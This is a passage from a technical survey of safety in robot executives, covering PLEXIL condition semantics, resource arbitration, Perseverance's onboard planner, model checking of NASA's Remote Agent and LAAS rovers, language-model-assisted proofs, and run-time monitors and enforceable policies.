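Suppose the drive node has the precondition `retracted`, and the cable to the drill's switch breaks, so that `retracted` is unknown. According to the PLEXIL semantics, a node executes if its start condition is true and its precondition "is not False". An unknown precondition meets that test, so the rover drives, whereas a cautious executive would keep it still. Likewise, the invariant aborts the node only when it becomes false, so a switch that fails halfway through the drive does not stop the rover. Plan authors could easily miss this, since the PLEXIL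 overview notes that preconditions often serve to verify that a node is safe to execute.

The operator `isKnown` gives false for an unknown value, so `isKnown(retracted) && retracted` blocks the drive if the switch fails. The order of the two parts matters. The PLEXIL reference describes "and" as working from left to right and stopping at the first part that is false or unknown, which becomes the result. With the parts reversed, a failed switch makes the result unknown and the rover drives. By the same description, `retracted && battery > 20` is unknown if the switch is broken, even if the battery reading is far below 20.

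Authors can also put the test in the start condition, which must be true before the node can start. The node then waits, instead of failing, until the switch recovers. Unless the author adds a time limit, the drive may begin hours later, when the reason for it has gone.

### Two nodes that start together

Now suppose the rover may drive and drill in either order, but not at the same time. A plan author might give each node a start condition about the other:

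```
Work: Concurrence
{
  Drive: { StartCondition Drill.state != EXECUTING; drive(); }
  Drill: { StartCondition Drive.state != EXECUTING; drill(); }
}
```

When the parent node starts to execute, both children become *waiting* in the same micro step. In the next micro step, the executive evaluates both start conditions. Neither child is executing yet, so both conditions are true, and the executive moves both children to *executing* together. It then sends both commands.

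Turning the start conditions into invariants does not help, because a macro step ends as soon as there is a command to send. Both commands would go out before the executive found both invariants false and aborted both nodes. According to the PLEXIL semantics chapter, the order of execution is unspecified when several nodes are eligible, so plan authors should encode the order in the plan if it matters.

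PLEXIL's lockstep execution always causes the fault when both nodes become ready together, but the fault can also occur in any executive that checks first and acts afterwards. To start driving, such an executive reads whether drilling is idle (R₁), then writes that driving has begun (W₁). To start drilling, it reads whether driving is idle (R₂), then writes that drilling has begun (W₂). If each read comes before its own write, the four operations can occur in six orders. Two are safe, R₁W₁R₂W₂ and R₂W₂R₁W₁. In the other four, both reads come before either write, so the executive reads both activities as idle and starts both, a timing fault that tests can easily miss.

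Each activity can instead write first, announcing itself before it reads, and withdraw if the other has also announced itself. The two activities can then never start together, because that would require R₁ to come before W₂ and R₂ before W₁, which is impossible if each write precedes its own read. But in four of the six orders both activities withdraw, so this scheme needs a tie-break.

The simpler solution is an *atomic reservation*, an indivisible operation that checks whether a resource is free and, if so, claims it. Two requests can then run in only two orders, and in both the resource is already taken when the later request is checked.

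### PLEXIL's resource arbiter

PLEXIL's *Resource Model* (2023) describes how commands can reserve the resources they need. For example, `drive` and `drill` could both name a resource called `chassis`. By default, a resource has a capacity of 1 and each command uses all of it. At the end of a macro step, the executive passes all new commands to a *resource arbiter*, which considers them in order of priority, sends on those that fit within the remaining capacity and marks the others as denied. Because all requests for `chassis` go through the arbiter, it cannot accept both commands at the same time.

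PLEXIL's *ResourceArbiter* (2023) specifies that a command receives all its resources or none, so a command that needs both the arm and the camera cannot hold the arm while it waits for the camera. If the executive aborts a command, the command's resources stay reserved until the robot acknowledges the abort, which is important for a rover that needs time to stop.

Denying a command can create a new hazard. PLEXIL's *Node State Diagrams* (2025) confirms that a denied command ends its node. If the node has no postcondition, its outcome is SUCCESS. For example, a plan might retract the drill and then drive. If another command is using the drill's motor, the arbiter denies the retraction, the node still succeeds, and the plan goes on to drive without having retracted the drill. To prevent this, the plan's author has to add a postcondition that the command itself succeeded, or use PLEXIL's `Checked`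 commands, which fail if the result is anything other than success.

A misspelled resource name can also let conflicting commands through. The arbiter takes resource names from the commands, and a name that appears in no configuration file gets a capacity of 1. If one node names `chassis` and the other `chasis`, the arbiter will probably treat them as two free resources and accept both commands.

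An author could use a shared variable as a lock instead of using the arbiter. But if two nodes assign to that variable simultaneously and the author has not given them priorities, the PLEXIL executive reports the conflict and aborts, which leaves the robot without its safety program.

Some planning languages let engineers declare an exclusion directly. NASA-AMMOS's *GlobalSchedulingCondition* documents a `mutex` rule that takes two lists of activity types and prevents any activity in one list from overlapping any in the other. The rule works in both directions, so an engineer who blocks driving during drilling cannot forget to block the reverse.

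### Perseverance's timelines

PLEXIL's arbiter checks each command against the resources available at that instant, regardless of how long the command will take. This is enough for a drill motor, but a battery that can power an activity now may then be too low to run the heaters at night.

The onboard planner of NASA's Mars rover Perseverance deals with this by projecting resources into the future. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, describes *timelines* for electrical power, battery charge and the number of sequence engines in use (the software slots that run sequences of commands). A timeline gives the predicted level of a resource at every moment of the schedule. If activity i runs from time sᵢ to time eᵢ and uses an amount uᵢ of a resource with capacity C, the schedule must satisfy, at every time t,

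Σ uᵢ ≤ C, summed over all activities with sᵢ ≤ t < eᵢ

Mutual exclusion is the special case in which C = 1 and each of the competing activities has uᵢ = 1. For power, C is the maximum number of watts, and activities may overlap as long as their total stays below it. Battery charge needs a different formula because the energy that an activity uses is still gone after the activity ends. With B(0) as the charge at the start of the schedule, the requirement is

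B(t) = B(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (power supplied − power used) dτ ≥ Bₘᵢₙ

The planner uses the timelines to find out when an activity may start. It begins with the period that the operators allow and removes every start time that would break a limit. Suppose a 30-minute activity needs the camera and 100 watts, and may start between 9:00 and 12:30. The power limit is 200 watts. A heater will use 120 watts from 10:00 to 11:00, and another activity will use the camera and 60 watts from 11:15 to 12:00. The new activity cannot start between 9:30 and 11:00, because it would overlap with the heater and bring the total to 220 watts. It also cannot start between 10:45 and 12:00, because the other activity would need the camera at the same time. It can therefore start between 9:00 and 9:30 or between 12:00 and 12:30. If the other camera activity must finish first, it can start only between 12:00 and 12:30.

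*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains that the planner takes activities in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. This keeps the computation short but reduces *permissiveness*, the amount of useful behaviour that a safety mechanism allows. If the planner puts a flexible camera activity at 9:00, it leaves out a lower-priority one that can run only at 9:15, even if moving the flexible one to noon would make room for both. The schedule still satisfies every limit in the timelines.

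Even so, planning is slow compared with execution. About 90 tasks share Perseverance's 133 MHz processor, and generating a new schedule takes six seconds on average and can take tens of seconds. The engineers therefore had a separate controller, which runs about once a second, decide when to start and stop activities. When the rover is idle, the controller can start the next activity early if that activity is eligible. If an activity is not eligible at its scheduled time, the controller delays it and eventually cancels it. The rover generates a new schedule when an activity fails, is cancelled, or ends much earlier or later than planned, among other events (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*).

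Because timelines are predictions, the engineers did not let the rover's safety depend on them. Other flight software below the planner checks the constraints on each activity, arbitrates resources, and monitors power, battery charge and temperatures. It also guards against mistakes in commands from human operators. The planner has no control over the periods reserved for communication, and it can only invoke command sequences, as operators did before.

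The planner entered regular operations in October 2023. In its first year it executed more than 200 plans with over 7,000 requested activities, and it added nearly 800 metres of driving by using time and energy that fixed schedules would have wasted. Gaines reports five anomalies that involved flaws in the planner's software. In two of them the rover missed an activity, once because the planner failed to schedule it and once because the rover rejected a plan file. This is a good record, but the layers below the planner contributed to it, so it does not show how safe the planner would be alone.

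The timelines also cover only the rules that engineers have encoded. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) report in *Mission Systems Engineering* that, for the 2021 landing, about 60 of the mission's roughly 800 flight rules had automated checks, and people had to check most of the others. To let the onboard planner run activities in parallel, the team had to fit its compatibility requirements into a limited number of resource bits.

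### Other kinds of executive

A state machine lists the robot's modes and the transitions between them. If driving and drilling are two modes of one machine, they exclude each other because the machine is in one mode at a time. A single machine becomes cumbersome when activities may overlap. For the camera example, it would need the nine allowed states, and adding an antenna that is either on or off could double that number. With declared rules, the engineer adds only the constraints that concern the antenna. Splitting the machine into several smaller ones keeps each one readable but brings back the problem of two activities starting together.

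Petri nets handle overlap better. In a Petri net, an action can occur only if each of its input places holds a token, and it removes those tokens when it occurs. A single `chassis` token is therefore an atomic reservation, since driving and drilling cannot both take it. AI4Europe (2021) describes Petri Net Plans, a robot language based on Petri nets, as more expressive than finite state machines and suitable for automatic analysis.

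In a behaviour tree, the executive repeatedly visits a tree of conditions and actions, starting at the root. A condition placed before an action serves as its precondition, and also as its invariant if the executive checks it again on every visit. The condition protects the action only in the branch where it is placed. If the drive action appears in three branches and only two check that the drill is raised, the rover can still drive with its drill lowered when the executive runs the third. Behaviour trees that run branches in parallel also need a way to reserve shared resources.

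Procedural executives run programs with loops, branches and recovery procedures, so they can express nearly anything, but their safety conditions may be scattered through the code. PLEXIL combines the control structures of a procedural language with declared conditions on each node. The LAAS architecture used both types of executive. A procedural executive called OpenPRS carried out plans, and R2C, below it, checked the resulting requests, so a mistake in a plan did not remove the constraints.

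ROS Index's *Executor* describes a plan executor for ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. The executor checks an action's requirements when the action starts, while it runs and when it ends. If they are not met, it cancels the whole plan, which is simpler than refusing a single request but abandons more of the mission.

### What the rules guarantee

The induction proof for the drill rule works for any set of forbidden states, under four conditions. The robot must start in an allowed state. Every change to a variable in the rules must pass through the executive. The executive must check the resulting state and record the change in one indivisible step. Its record must also match the robot's actual state. If all four conditions hold, the robot never enters a forbidden state, whatever requests the planner sends.

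The drill that slips out of its mount violates the second condition because its position changes without a command. A rule can hold without exception only if all its variables change solely on command. For rules that involve other variables, engineers need a deadline, such as the two seconds allowed for stopping, or a margin.

Old data breaks the last condition even if every sensor works. PLEXIL allows the outside world to change during a macro step, so some decisions may rest on outdated values. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot covers 30 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, which would use up more than half of a 0.5-metre safety distance. The PLEXIL arbiter does not query the robot, so if a technician starts the drill from another program, the arbiter still counts it as free.

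Rules about the current state also have limits that better sensors would not remove. R2C's camera constraints cannot express "drill only where the rover has already taken a picture" unless somebody adds a variable that records past pictures. A rule that refers only to whether the rover is driving cannot distinguish a drive into a crater from one across flat ground. Engineers can add the destination as a condition, but someone then has to decide which places are safe, usually from a map that may be wrong.

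Refusing or aborting an action is not always enough. When a PLEXIL node fails, the executive aborts the node's children without any clean-up. For example, if an invariant on battery charge stops the drilling node, the drill stops in the rock, and the rule against driving with the drill down then keeps the rover where it is. The plan needs a separate node, outside the failed one, to retract the drill, and the invariant must trigger early enough to leave power for the retraction.

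## Checking executives and plans before the robot runs

An executive that checks a request in one step and starts the activity in the next can let driving and drilling begin together. Tests rarely expose this fault, but a model checker can find it by examining only nine states.

### The search, step by step

Give driving and drilling three phases each. An activity is *idle*, *cleared* (the executive has approved the request but has not started the activity) or *running*. Three events change the phase:

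- *Clear* leads from idle to cleared, provided that the other activity is not running.
- *Start* leads from cleared to running.
- *Stop* leads from running back to idle.

A global state is a pair whose first element is the phase of driving. The property is that (running, running) never occurs. The checker keeps a list of states it has found and a queue of states whose successors it still has to compute. Both start with (idle, idle). The checker takes the first state from the queue, computes every state that one event can lead to from there, checks each against the property, and adds the new ones to the list and the queue. It also records which state and event led to each new state.

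| State taken from the queue | New states | States seen before |
|---|---|---|
| (idle, idle) | (cleared, idle), (idle, cleared) | |
| (cleared, idle) | (running, idle), (cleared, cleared) | |
| (idle, cleared) | (idle, running) | (cleared, cleared) |
| (running, idle) | | (idle, idle) |
| (cleared, cleared) | (running, cleared), (cleared, running) | |
| (idle, running) | | (idle, idle) |
| (running, cleared) | (running, running), a violation | (idle, cleared) |

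The checker now follows its records back to the start and prints the counterexample: *clear drive*, *clear drill*, *start drive*, *start drill*. No shorter one exists, because the queue orders states by their distance from the start.

The engineer repairs the executive by changing the condition on *clear* to require that the other activity be idle. Clearing then works as an atomic reservation. The search now finds five states in total, and none violates the property, so the property holds in this model. The same search detects deadlocks, which are states that no event leads out of.

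To find a violation of a liveness property, the checker looks for a loop, because no single state can violate such a property. The property "the rover eventually drives" fails even in the repaired executive, because drilling can clear, start and stop forever. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how the model checker SPIN handles temporal formulas. SPIN turns the negated formula into an automaton that accepts only traces that violate the original formula, combines this automaton with the model, and searches for a trace that both allow. It searches depth-first, following one path as far as it goes before trying another, so its counterexamples can be longer than necessary.

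### A drone's takeoff as an automaton

Real executives also have timers, sensors and actions that can fail. *ProSkill* (Ingrand, 2024) presents a language for programming executives and uses it for a drone that surveys an area. The basic unit is a *skill*, which combines one command to the robot with its conditions and effects.

The takeoff skill has four preconditions: nothing else controls the drone's motion, the drone is on the ground, the battery is good, and the position estimate is valid. Its start effect changes the variable *motion* from Free to Controlled. While the skill runs, two invariants require that *motion* stay Controlled and that the battery not become critical. The skill should take between one and three seconds.

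A translator turns this description into an automaton with two states, *idle* and *run*:

1. In *idle*, the automaton waits for the mission program to call it.
2. If all four preconditions hold, a single transition sets *motion* to Controlled and leads to *run*. Otherwise the automaton returns control to the mission program and stays in *idle*.
3. In *run*, there are six possible outcomes. The drone reaches its altitude, fails and stays on the ground, or fails in the air, each after one to three seconds. An interruption or the loss of either invariant can also end the skill.
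4. The automaton records the outcome and returns to *idle*. Unless the skill ended because something else had changed *motion*, it sets *motion* back to Free.

The check and the start effect happen in one transition, so takeoff reserves *motion* atomically. No other skill that requires free motion can start during takeoff.

The checker explores all six possible outcomes of a takeoff, whereas a real flight produces only one. It combines these outcomes with an environment automaton that can produce any sensor event at any time, such as a critical battery level just after takeoff begins.

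The translator also generates a standard set of properties for the checker to test. These cover whether a variable can make a forbidden change, such as the battery jumping from good to critical, and whether each skill can run, succeed, fail, violate its invariant or be interrupted. They also cover whether the whole mission can finish too early or too late. Engineers can add their own properties, for example that if the battery becomes critical in flight, a landing command follows within one time unit.

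Ingrand found some of the results puzzling but correct. The landing skill's invariant can never fail in this setup, so it adds no protection. The mission can exceed its 120-second limit because the program waits for a valid position with no timeout.

The standard properties miss other faults. In the published takeoff automaton, refusing a call does not clear the recorded outcome of the previous call. The mission uses one skill to fly to two waypoints, then tests whether that skill succeeded. If the waypoint automaton works like the takeoff automaton and refuses the second call, the mission could read the first call's success and report that it accomplished everything. An engineer would have to write a separate property to catch this.

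### From 153 transitions to 23 billion

The drone's program compiles to a Petri net with only 97 places and 153 transitions, but the net has 1,545,614,784 reachable state classes and 23,154,942,608 transitions between them. Ingrand reports that computing them took 112 hours and 17 minutes on one processor.

A *state class* groups states that differ only in their clock values. Takeoff could end after 1.5 seconds, 1.51 seconds, or any other time in its interval, so there are infinitely many individual states. The checker instead stores inequalities such as 1 ≤ t ≤ 3, so one class covers every time that satisfies them.

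The number of classes is large because each part of the model multiplies the possible combinations. The drone has seven state variables with 5, 2, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 2 possible values, which gives 1,440 combinations before including the states of any skill. The full model runs 29 automata in parallel, each with its own progress and some with timers. Another independent variable with three values could triple the total and extend the computation from under five days to two weeks.

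One remedy is *abstraction*, which replaces the model with a less detailed one. ProSkill already does this for the position estimate. Its model represents the estimate only as valid, coarse or invalid, and a separate program computes which value applies. ProSkill has to abstract some quantities because its formal language has no decimal numbers. If the less detailed model allows everything that the original allows, a safety proof for it also covers the original. However, it may also allow traces that the real program cannot produce, which can cause false alarms.

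### NASA's Remote Agent

In May 1999, an AI program called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's spacecraft Deep Space 1. The program's executive ran many tasks at once. A task that needed the camera on, for example, locked that property in a table so that no other task could switch the camera off. A background program compared the table with the spacecraft's state and interrupted the affected tasks when a locked property no longer held.

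Two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues had checked this mechanism with SPIN. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks and properties. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks and the verification about one week, with individual searches lasting 20 seconds at most. The effort revealed five errors, one of them in the background program:

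1. The program finds the table consistent and compares its event counters, which show nothing new.
2. It therefore decides to sleep until the next event.
3. Before it falls asleep, a property fails. The counter goes up and a signal goes out, but nothing is waiting for the signal yet.
4. The program goes to sleep, and the failed property goes unnoticed.

As with the two requests to drive and drill, something changes after a check but before the action that relies on it. The researchers proposed combining the comparison and the decision to sleep into a single step that cannot be interrupted.

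Programmers later wrote another part of the executive with the same error, and nobody model-checked that part. Less than 24 hours after the Remote Agent took control, two of its tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. More than 300 hours of testing on the flight testbed had not triggered this deadlock, and Muscettola, a member of the team, told McHale that about 3,000 runs on Earth had not shown it either. The team found the cause the same day and completed the experiment that Friday. It also wrote a patch, but mission staff chose not to install it because it had received little testing and the deadlock was unlikely to recur.

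A group at NASA then tried to find the error from the source code alone, without contact with the people who had diagnosed it. Within a weekend, some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines and others turned them into a small Java model. Java PathFinder, a tool that translated Java into SPIN's language, reported the deadlock. This is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that the tool would have found the error unaided, since members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997.

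The event counters also caused a state explosion, because they can grow without limit. The group first made them return to 0 after 2, without proving that this preserved the error. A second tool used *predicate abstraction*, which replaces numbers with true-or-false statements about them, such as "the task's count equals the event's count". When an event arrives, this statement becomes false if it was true, but if it was already false, its new value is often unknown and the checker tries both. The tool derives these updates with an automatic prover instead of relying on an engineer's judgement that the abstraction leaves out nothing important.

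### Checking a rover in parts

Composition, the second remedy for state explosion, avoids building the global state space. LAAS applied it to the rover Dala after modelling the rover's functional modules in the BIP framework. Five of these modules together have 171 components and 2.9 × 10⁹⁰ states. At the speed of the drone's checker, listing the states would take about 10⁷⁹ years. Using composition, Bensalem and colleagues confirmed in 5 minutes and 5 seconds that synchronisation between the modules cannot cause a deadlock.

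Their tool, D-Finder, computes an invariant for each component and further invariants from the connections between components. It then checks whether any deadlock state satisfies all of them. If there is no such state, the system is free of deadlocks. Otherwise, someone has to investigate, because the state may be unreachable. In an earlier study by Bensalem and colleagues, D-Finder left several potential deadlocks, and a reachability search on a simplified model then ruled them all out.

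That study also checked two other kinds of property. One was an ordering rule, that navigation must not start before the command to set the speed has finished. A model checker confirmed it. The other was data freshness. The navigation module steers by an obstacle map that another module writes, and an old map can lead it into an obstacle. The rule is

t(read) − t(write) ≤ δ

where the researchers set δ to 20 milliseconds. To check it, they added an *observer*, a component that counts the time since the last write and enters a state called ERROR if a read comes too late. The timing question thus becomes a reachability question, whether any trace leads to ERROR.

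Enforcing freshness on the robot turned out to be harder than checking it. The team later added a rule that the navigation module may not read a map above a certain age, and D-Finder found a deadlock:

1. The map reaches the age limit, so the rule blocks the read.
2. The navigation module's scheduler waits for the read.
3. All modules advance on a shared clock tick, and the tick cannot occur while one module is unable to take part.
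4. The mapping module therefore stops as well, and the map never becomes fresh again.

The team's first repair aborted the drive whenever the map was too old. D-Finder found that the deadlock still occurred when the drive was already aborting and could not accept a second abort. The final version sends an abort only if the drive is still running. Without these checks, a rule meant to protect the rover from obstacles could have frozen the software that controls its wheels.

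The BIP model also runs the robot, and Bensalem and colleagues measured how much processor time this adds. On a short mission, the modules used 279 seconds of processor time under BIP and 27 seconds without it. BIP lengthened the mission of about four and a half minutes by only about four seconds, because the rover spends most of its time moving, turning cameras and sending pictures. For a fair comparison, the team left the safety constraints out of the BIP model, so these figures include the load from the BIP engine but not from the constraints. Much of the load came from the engine running without pause, and limiting it to 25 cycles per second cut the load in half.

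### Errors in the language of the plans

A plan can be correct and still fail because of a flaw in the language used to execute it. PLEXIL, NASA's plan language, seemed well protected against such flaws. Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu (2007) gave it a mathematical semantics for studying properties such as determinism and termination, and researchers proved determinism with a proof assistant. *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language*, by Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues, presents a model checker built on that semantics. The tool automatically translates a plan's preconditions, invariants or postconditions into temporal formulas and displays any counterexample step by step.

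In *Analysis and Testing of PLEXIL Plans*, Biatek, Whalen and colleagues (2014) report two errors they found in the PLEXIL language. They translated plans into Java and ran them by *symbolic execution*, which represents sensor values as symbols instead of specific numbers. At each branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition that leads to each. A solver then finds concrete values for every path, and each set of values becomes a test.

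One error made a node stop responding if the condition of an if-then-else was unknown, for example because a sensor had failed. The other was a missing transition between node states, which made nodes execute out of order. A test case that exposed this second error crashed NASA's own executive. The PLEXIL team fixed both errors.

The earlier proofs were correct, but the proof of determinism could not expose the first error because a language that always gets stuck in the same place is still deterministic. To catch the error, somebody would have had to state that every if-then-else eventually finishes, even when its condition is unknown. The method is also limited by search depth. On a plan for part of the International Space Station, the analysis took under a minute at a depth of 5 but exceeded its 20-minute limit at a depth of 15.

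### Skills, behaviour trees and agents

SkiNet resembles ProSkill and uses the same verification tools. It translates skills written in ONERA's *Robot Skill Language*, in which a resource, such as a sensor or the authority to command the robot, is a state machine with declared transitions. SkiNet's skills do not currently include durations, so it cannot check whether a mission can overrun its time limit. While the robot runs, SkiNet monitors the ordinary program, whereas ProSkill executes the formal model. In *A formal framework for the specification and verification of robotic skills composition*, Pelletier, Lesire and Godary-Dejean (2025) add patterns for combining skills, each with its own Petri net. Their tool generates both the formal models and the controller's code from one description, and they tried it on an industrial inspection mission.

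Behaviour trees are popular with robot developers, but Ingrand notes that they have no explicit notion of time and are usually checked with special-purpose procedures. He has since worked on formal models of behaviour trees in the language that ProSkill uses. If one branch starts the wheels without checking the drill, a model checker finds that G ¬(moving ∧ down) fails and returns a counterexample through that branch.

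Some executives are *agent programs*, which choose among plans according to what the agent currently believes and what goals it has. An agent for the rover could have two plans for reaching a rock: if it believes the drill is up, drive; if it believes the drill is down, retract it first. Each state in the model then contains the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it has begun. The checker adds and removes beliefs in every possible way, as sensors might, and tests formulas such as

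G (believes(down) → ¬startdrive)

The proof covers the agent's choices but not the accuracy of its information. If the drill switch is stuck, the agent can satisfy the formula and still drive with the drill in the rock. Any remaining fault of this kind must therefore lie in the sensing or the motors. Little of this work has reached robots, as the example of PRS, the procedural system that LAAS used as an executive, shows. Ingrand cites one translation of PRS programs into Petri nets and one formal semantics, and he found that nobody had used either to verify a robot's skills.

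### When outcomes have probabilities

The checks so far treat an outcome as possible or impossible, however rare it is. *Probabilistic model checking* gives each transition a probability and computes how likely a property is to hold. Take the requirement that the rover's wheels stop within two seconds with a probability of at least 0.99. If the brakes succeed with probability 0.9 in each second, the probability xₖ of stopping within k seconds is

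x₀ = 0, xₖ = 0.9 + 0.1 · xₖ₋₁

so x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.99, and the rover just meets the requirement. The checker solves such equations for every state of the model at once.

The answer depends heavily on the equations' assumption that each second is an independent attempt to brake. If the brake is seized and never engages in one braking event out of 200, the probability falls to 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.985 and the requirement fails. Field data on how often the brakes stop the rover in the first second would look almost the same in either case.

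Large models need a cheaper method. *Statistical model checking* simulates many random runs and counts how many satisfy the property. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most α of being further off, it is enough to simulate

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

runs, however many states the model has. For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, that is about 18,400 runs, and ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. Ingrand considers this a possible extension of ProSkill but points out that it gives up logical proof. A deadlock as rare as the Remote Agent's could easily be absent from 18,400 simulated runs, as it was from some 3,000 real ones.

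### The model and the program

All of these checks examine a model rather than the program the robot runs. The 500-line model of the Remote Agent left out most of the code it represented. Havelund and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed errors as a result, although every error they found in the model also existed in the code. They argued for checking source code directly, because code always contains details that a design lacks, and any of these can cause a failure.

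With ProSkill and BIP, the verified model is also the program that runs, so nobody has to prove that a separate implementation matches it. For the drone, an engine called Hippo executes the Petri net 100 times per second, evaluating the preconditions, sending the commands and receiving the sensor events. In several flights, the drone surveyed its area as intended and landed when its battery became critical.

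The checker doesn't examine the commands themselves, which are ordinary C or C++ functions. In the checked model, takeoff always ends in one of its declared outcomes within one to three seconds. If a gust delays takeoff to four seconds, the real run is not among the traces that the checker explored. Hippo detects and reports the overrun, so the engineer learns that the proof no longer covers that flight.

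An abstract model is faster to check, but the robot can only run a complete one. Ingrand suggests keeping both versions, which would again raise the question of whether they agree.

### What it costs to prove the code

Proving the remaining code correct used to be practical only for a few small programs. The standard example is the operating-system kernel seL4. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the kernel's proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each of its 8,700 lines of C.

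Language models have made formal verification feasible at a much larger scale. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that they are well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines, 900 times that of the seL4 proof.

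The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points that developers use for automated testing, and they hold for inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

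Such proofs would help a robot, because its functional level uses libraries to decode images and messages, and a memory error in one of them could overwrite the executive's record of whether the drill is down. But a program with no memory errors can still order the wheels to turn while the drill is in the rock. The test programs are single-threaded, so these proofs would not have covered the Remote Agent's deadlock, which required two tasks. An executive normally runs until somebody switches it off, so "exits normally" is the wrong property to prove for it. The model of the processor also contains no motors, brakes or sensors.

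Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, but their claim fits the Remote Agent project, where building the model took 12 person-weeks and checking it took one week. Language models are starting to reduce the modelling work as well. Tolmach and Klaus describe a developer at Anthropic who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise an existing software kit, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. For a robot, an engineer would still have to supply how long the brakes take and how often the drill's switch sticks, because the source code contains neither number.

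## What a run-time monitor can detect and enforce

A proof made before the mission relies on figures such as the braking time, and the real robot may not match them. A run-time monitor checks the robot's actual behaviour against a formula. Some monitors only report violations, while others block or replace the command that would cause one.

### From a formula to an automaton

Turning a temporal formula into a monitor involves separating what the formula requires now from what it requires later. For example, G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ X G φ, which means that φ holds now and G φ holds from the next step on. The monitor checks the first part against the current state, leaving only the remainder to check later. Each distinct remainder becomes a state of the monitor's automaton.

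The remainder of the drill rule, G ¬(moving ∧ down), is the rule itself until the rover moves with its drill down. From then on, the remainder is "false".

The deadline rule needs some memory. Call it D:

D = G((moving ∧ down) → F[0,2] ¬moving)

When the rover moves with its drill down, the wheels have two more steps to stop, so the remainder is D ∧ F[0,1] ¬moving. If the wheels are still turning after one step, the remainder becomes D ∧ ¬moving, and if they are still turning after two, it becomes false. If they stop in time, it returns to D. The automaton has four states, however long the mission lasts.

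Here are both monitors on a short trace with one step per second:

| Second | Event | State | Drill rule | Remainder of the deadline rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start drive | {moving} | undecided | D |
| 2 | stop drive | {} | undecided | D |
| 3 | start drill | {down} | undecided | D |
| 4 | start drive | {moving, down} | violated | D ∧ F[0,1] ¬moving |
| 5 | none | {moving, down} | violated | D ∧ ¬moving |
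| 6 | stop drive | {down} | violated | D |

The rover broke the drill rule in second 4, and stopping in second 6 does not undo that. It kept the deadline rule with no time to spare.

### Three verdicts

After each step, a monitor gives one of three verdicts, which Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, write as ⊤, ⊥ and ?:

- *Satisfied* (⊤): every continuation of the run satisfies the formula.
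- *Violated* (⊥): no continuation satisfies it.
- *Undecided* (?): some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

The monitor can never report the drill rule as "satisfied", because the rover could still break it later. It can confirm F onsite, which requires the rover to reach a drilling site eventually, but it can never refute it. It can neither confirm nor refute G(picture → F sent), which requires the rover to eventually send a picture after taking one. Whatever has happened so far, the rover could still send every picture, or take another and never send it.

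The monitor R2U2 uses a logic that requires a time bound on every temporal operator (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025, *R2U2 Playground*). Every formula therefore gets a final verdict within a known time.

Some monitors split the verdict "undecided" into "satisfied so far" and "violated so far". ROSMonitoring, a tool for robots, blocks a request if the verdict is "violated" or "violated so far". This suits many rules but could be too strict for the picture formula. Just after the rover takes a picture, the formula is "violated so far" because the picture is still unsent, so the monitor might block every request to take one.

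### What halting can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that observe a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The mechanism observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. This excludes requirements such as "the rover returns from at least 99% of its missions".
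2. The mechanism cannot use future events. If the run so far is unacceptable, it must halt the program immediately, even if the next step would have put things right, because the program might end before that step.
3. It must reject an unacceptable run after finitely many steps.

Every unacceptable run therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is what defines a safety property.

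The mechanism enforces the drill rule by running an automaton alongside the program and passing the automaton each step before the program takes it. When the drill is down, the automaton has no transition for *start drive*, so the mechanism halts the program before the wheels turn. R2C, the LAAS request checker, can instead reject one request and let the program continue.

Some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting a program. For example, a monitor cannot guarantee that "every picture reaches the orbiter within two hours" by halting the rover's program, because the clock keeps running. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, makes this limit exact by distinguishing *controllable* actions, which the mechanism can prevent, from *only observable* ones, such as a clock tick. A policy is enforceable only if every violation occurs at a controllable action.

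One of their example policies forbids logins for three time units after a failure. It is enforceable because the mechanism can refuse the login, although it cannot prevent the failure. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of a request. It is not enforceable, because a run without a delivery is still acceptable after three ticks, and the mechanism cannot prevent the fourth tick, which breaks the policy.

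The rover's monitor can block a *start drive* command, but it can only observe a drill slipping out of its mount. It therefore cannot enforce the drill rule without exception, but it can enforce the weaker rule that no new drive starts after a slip.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker set two requirements for enforcement. A mechanism must be *sound*, meaning that the behaviour it lets through always satisfies the property, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves every run that already satisfied the property. Transparency rules out mechanisms that keep a system safe by never letting it do anything.

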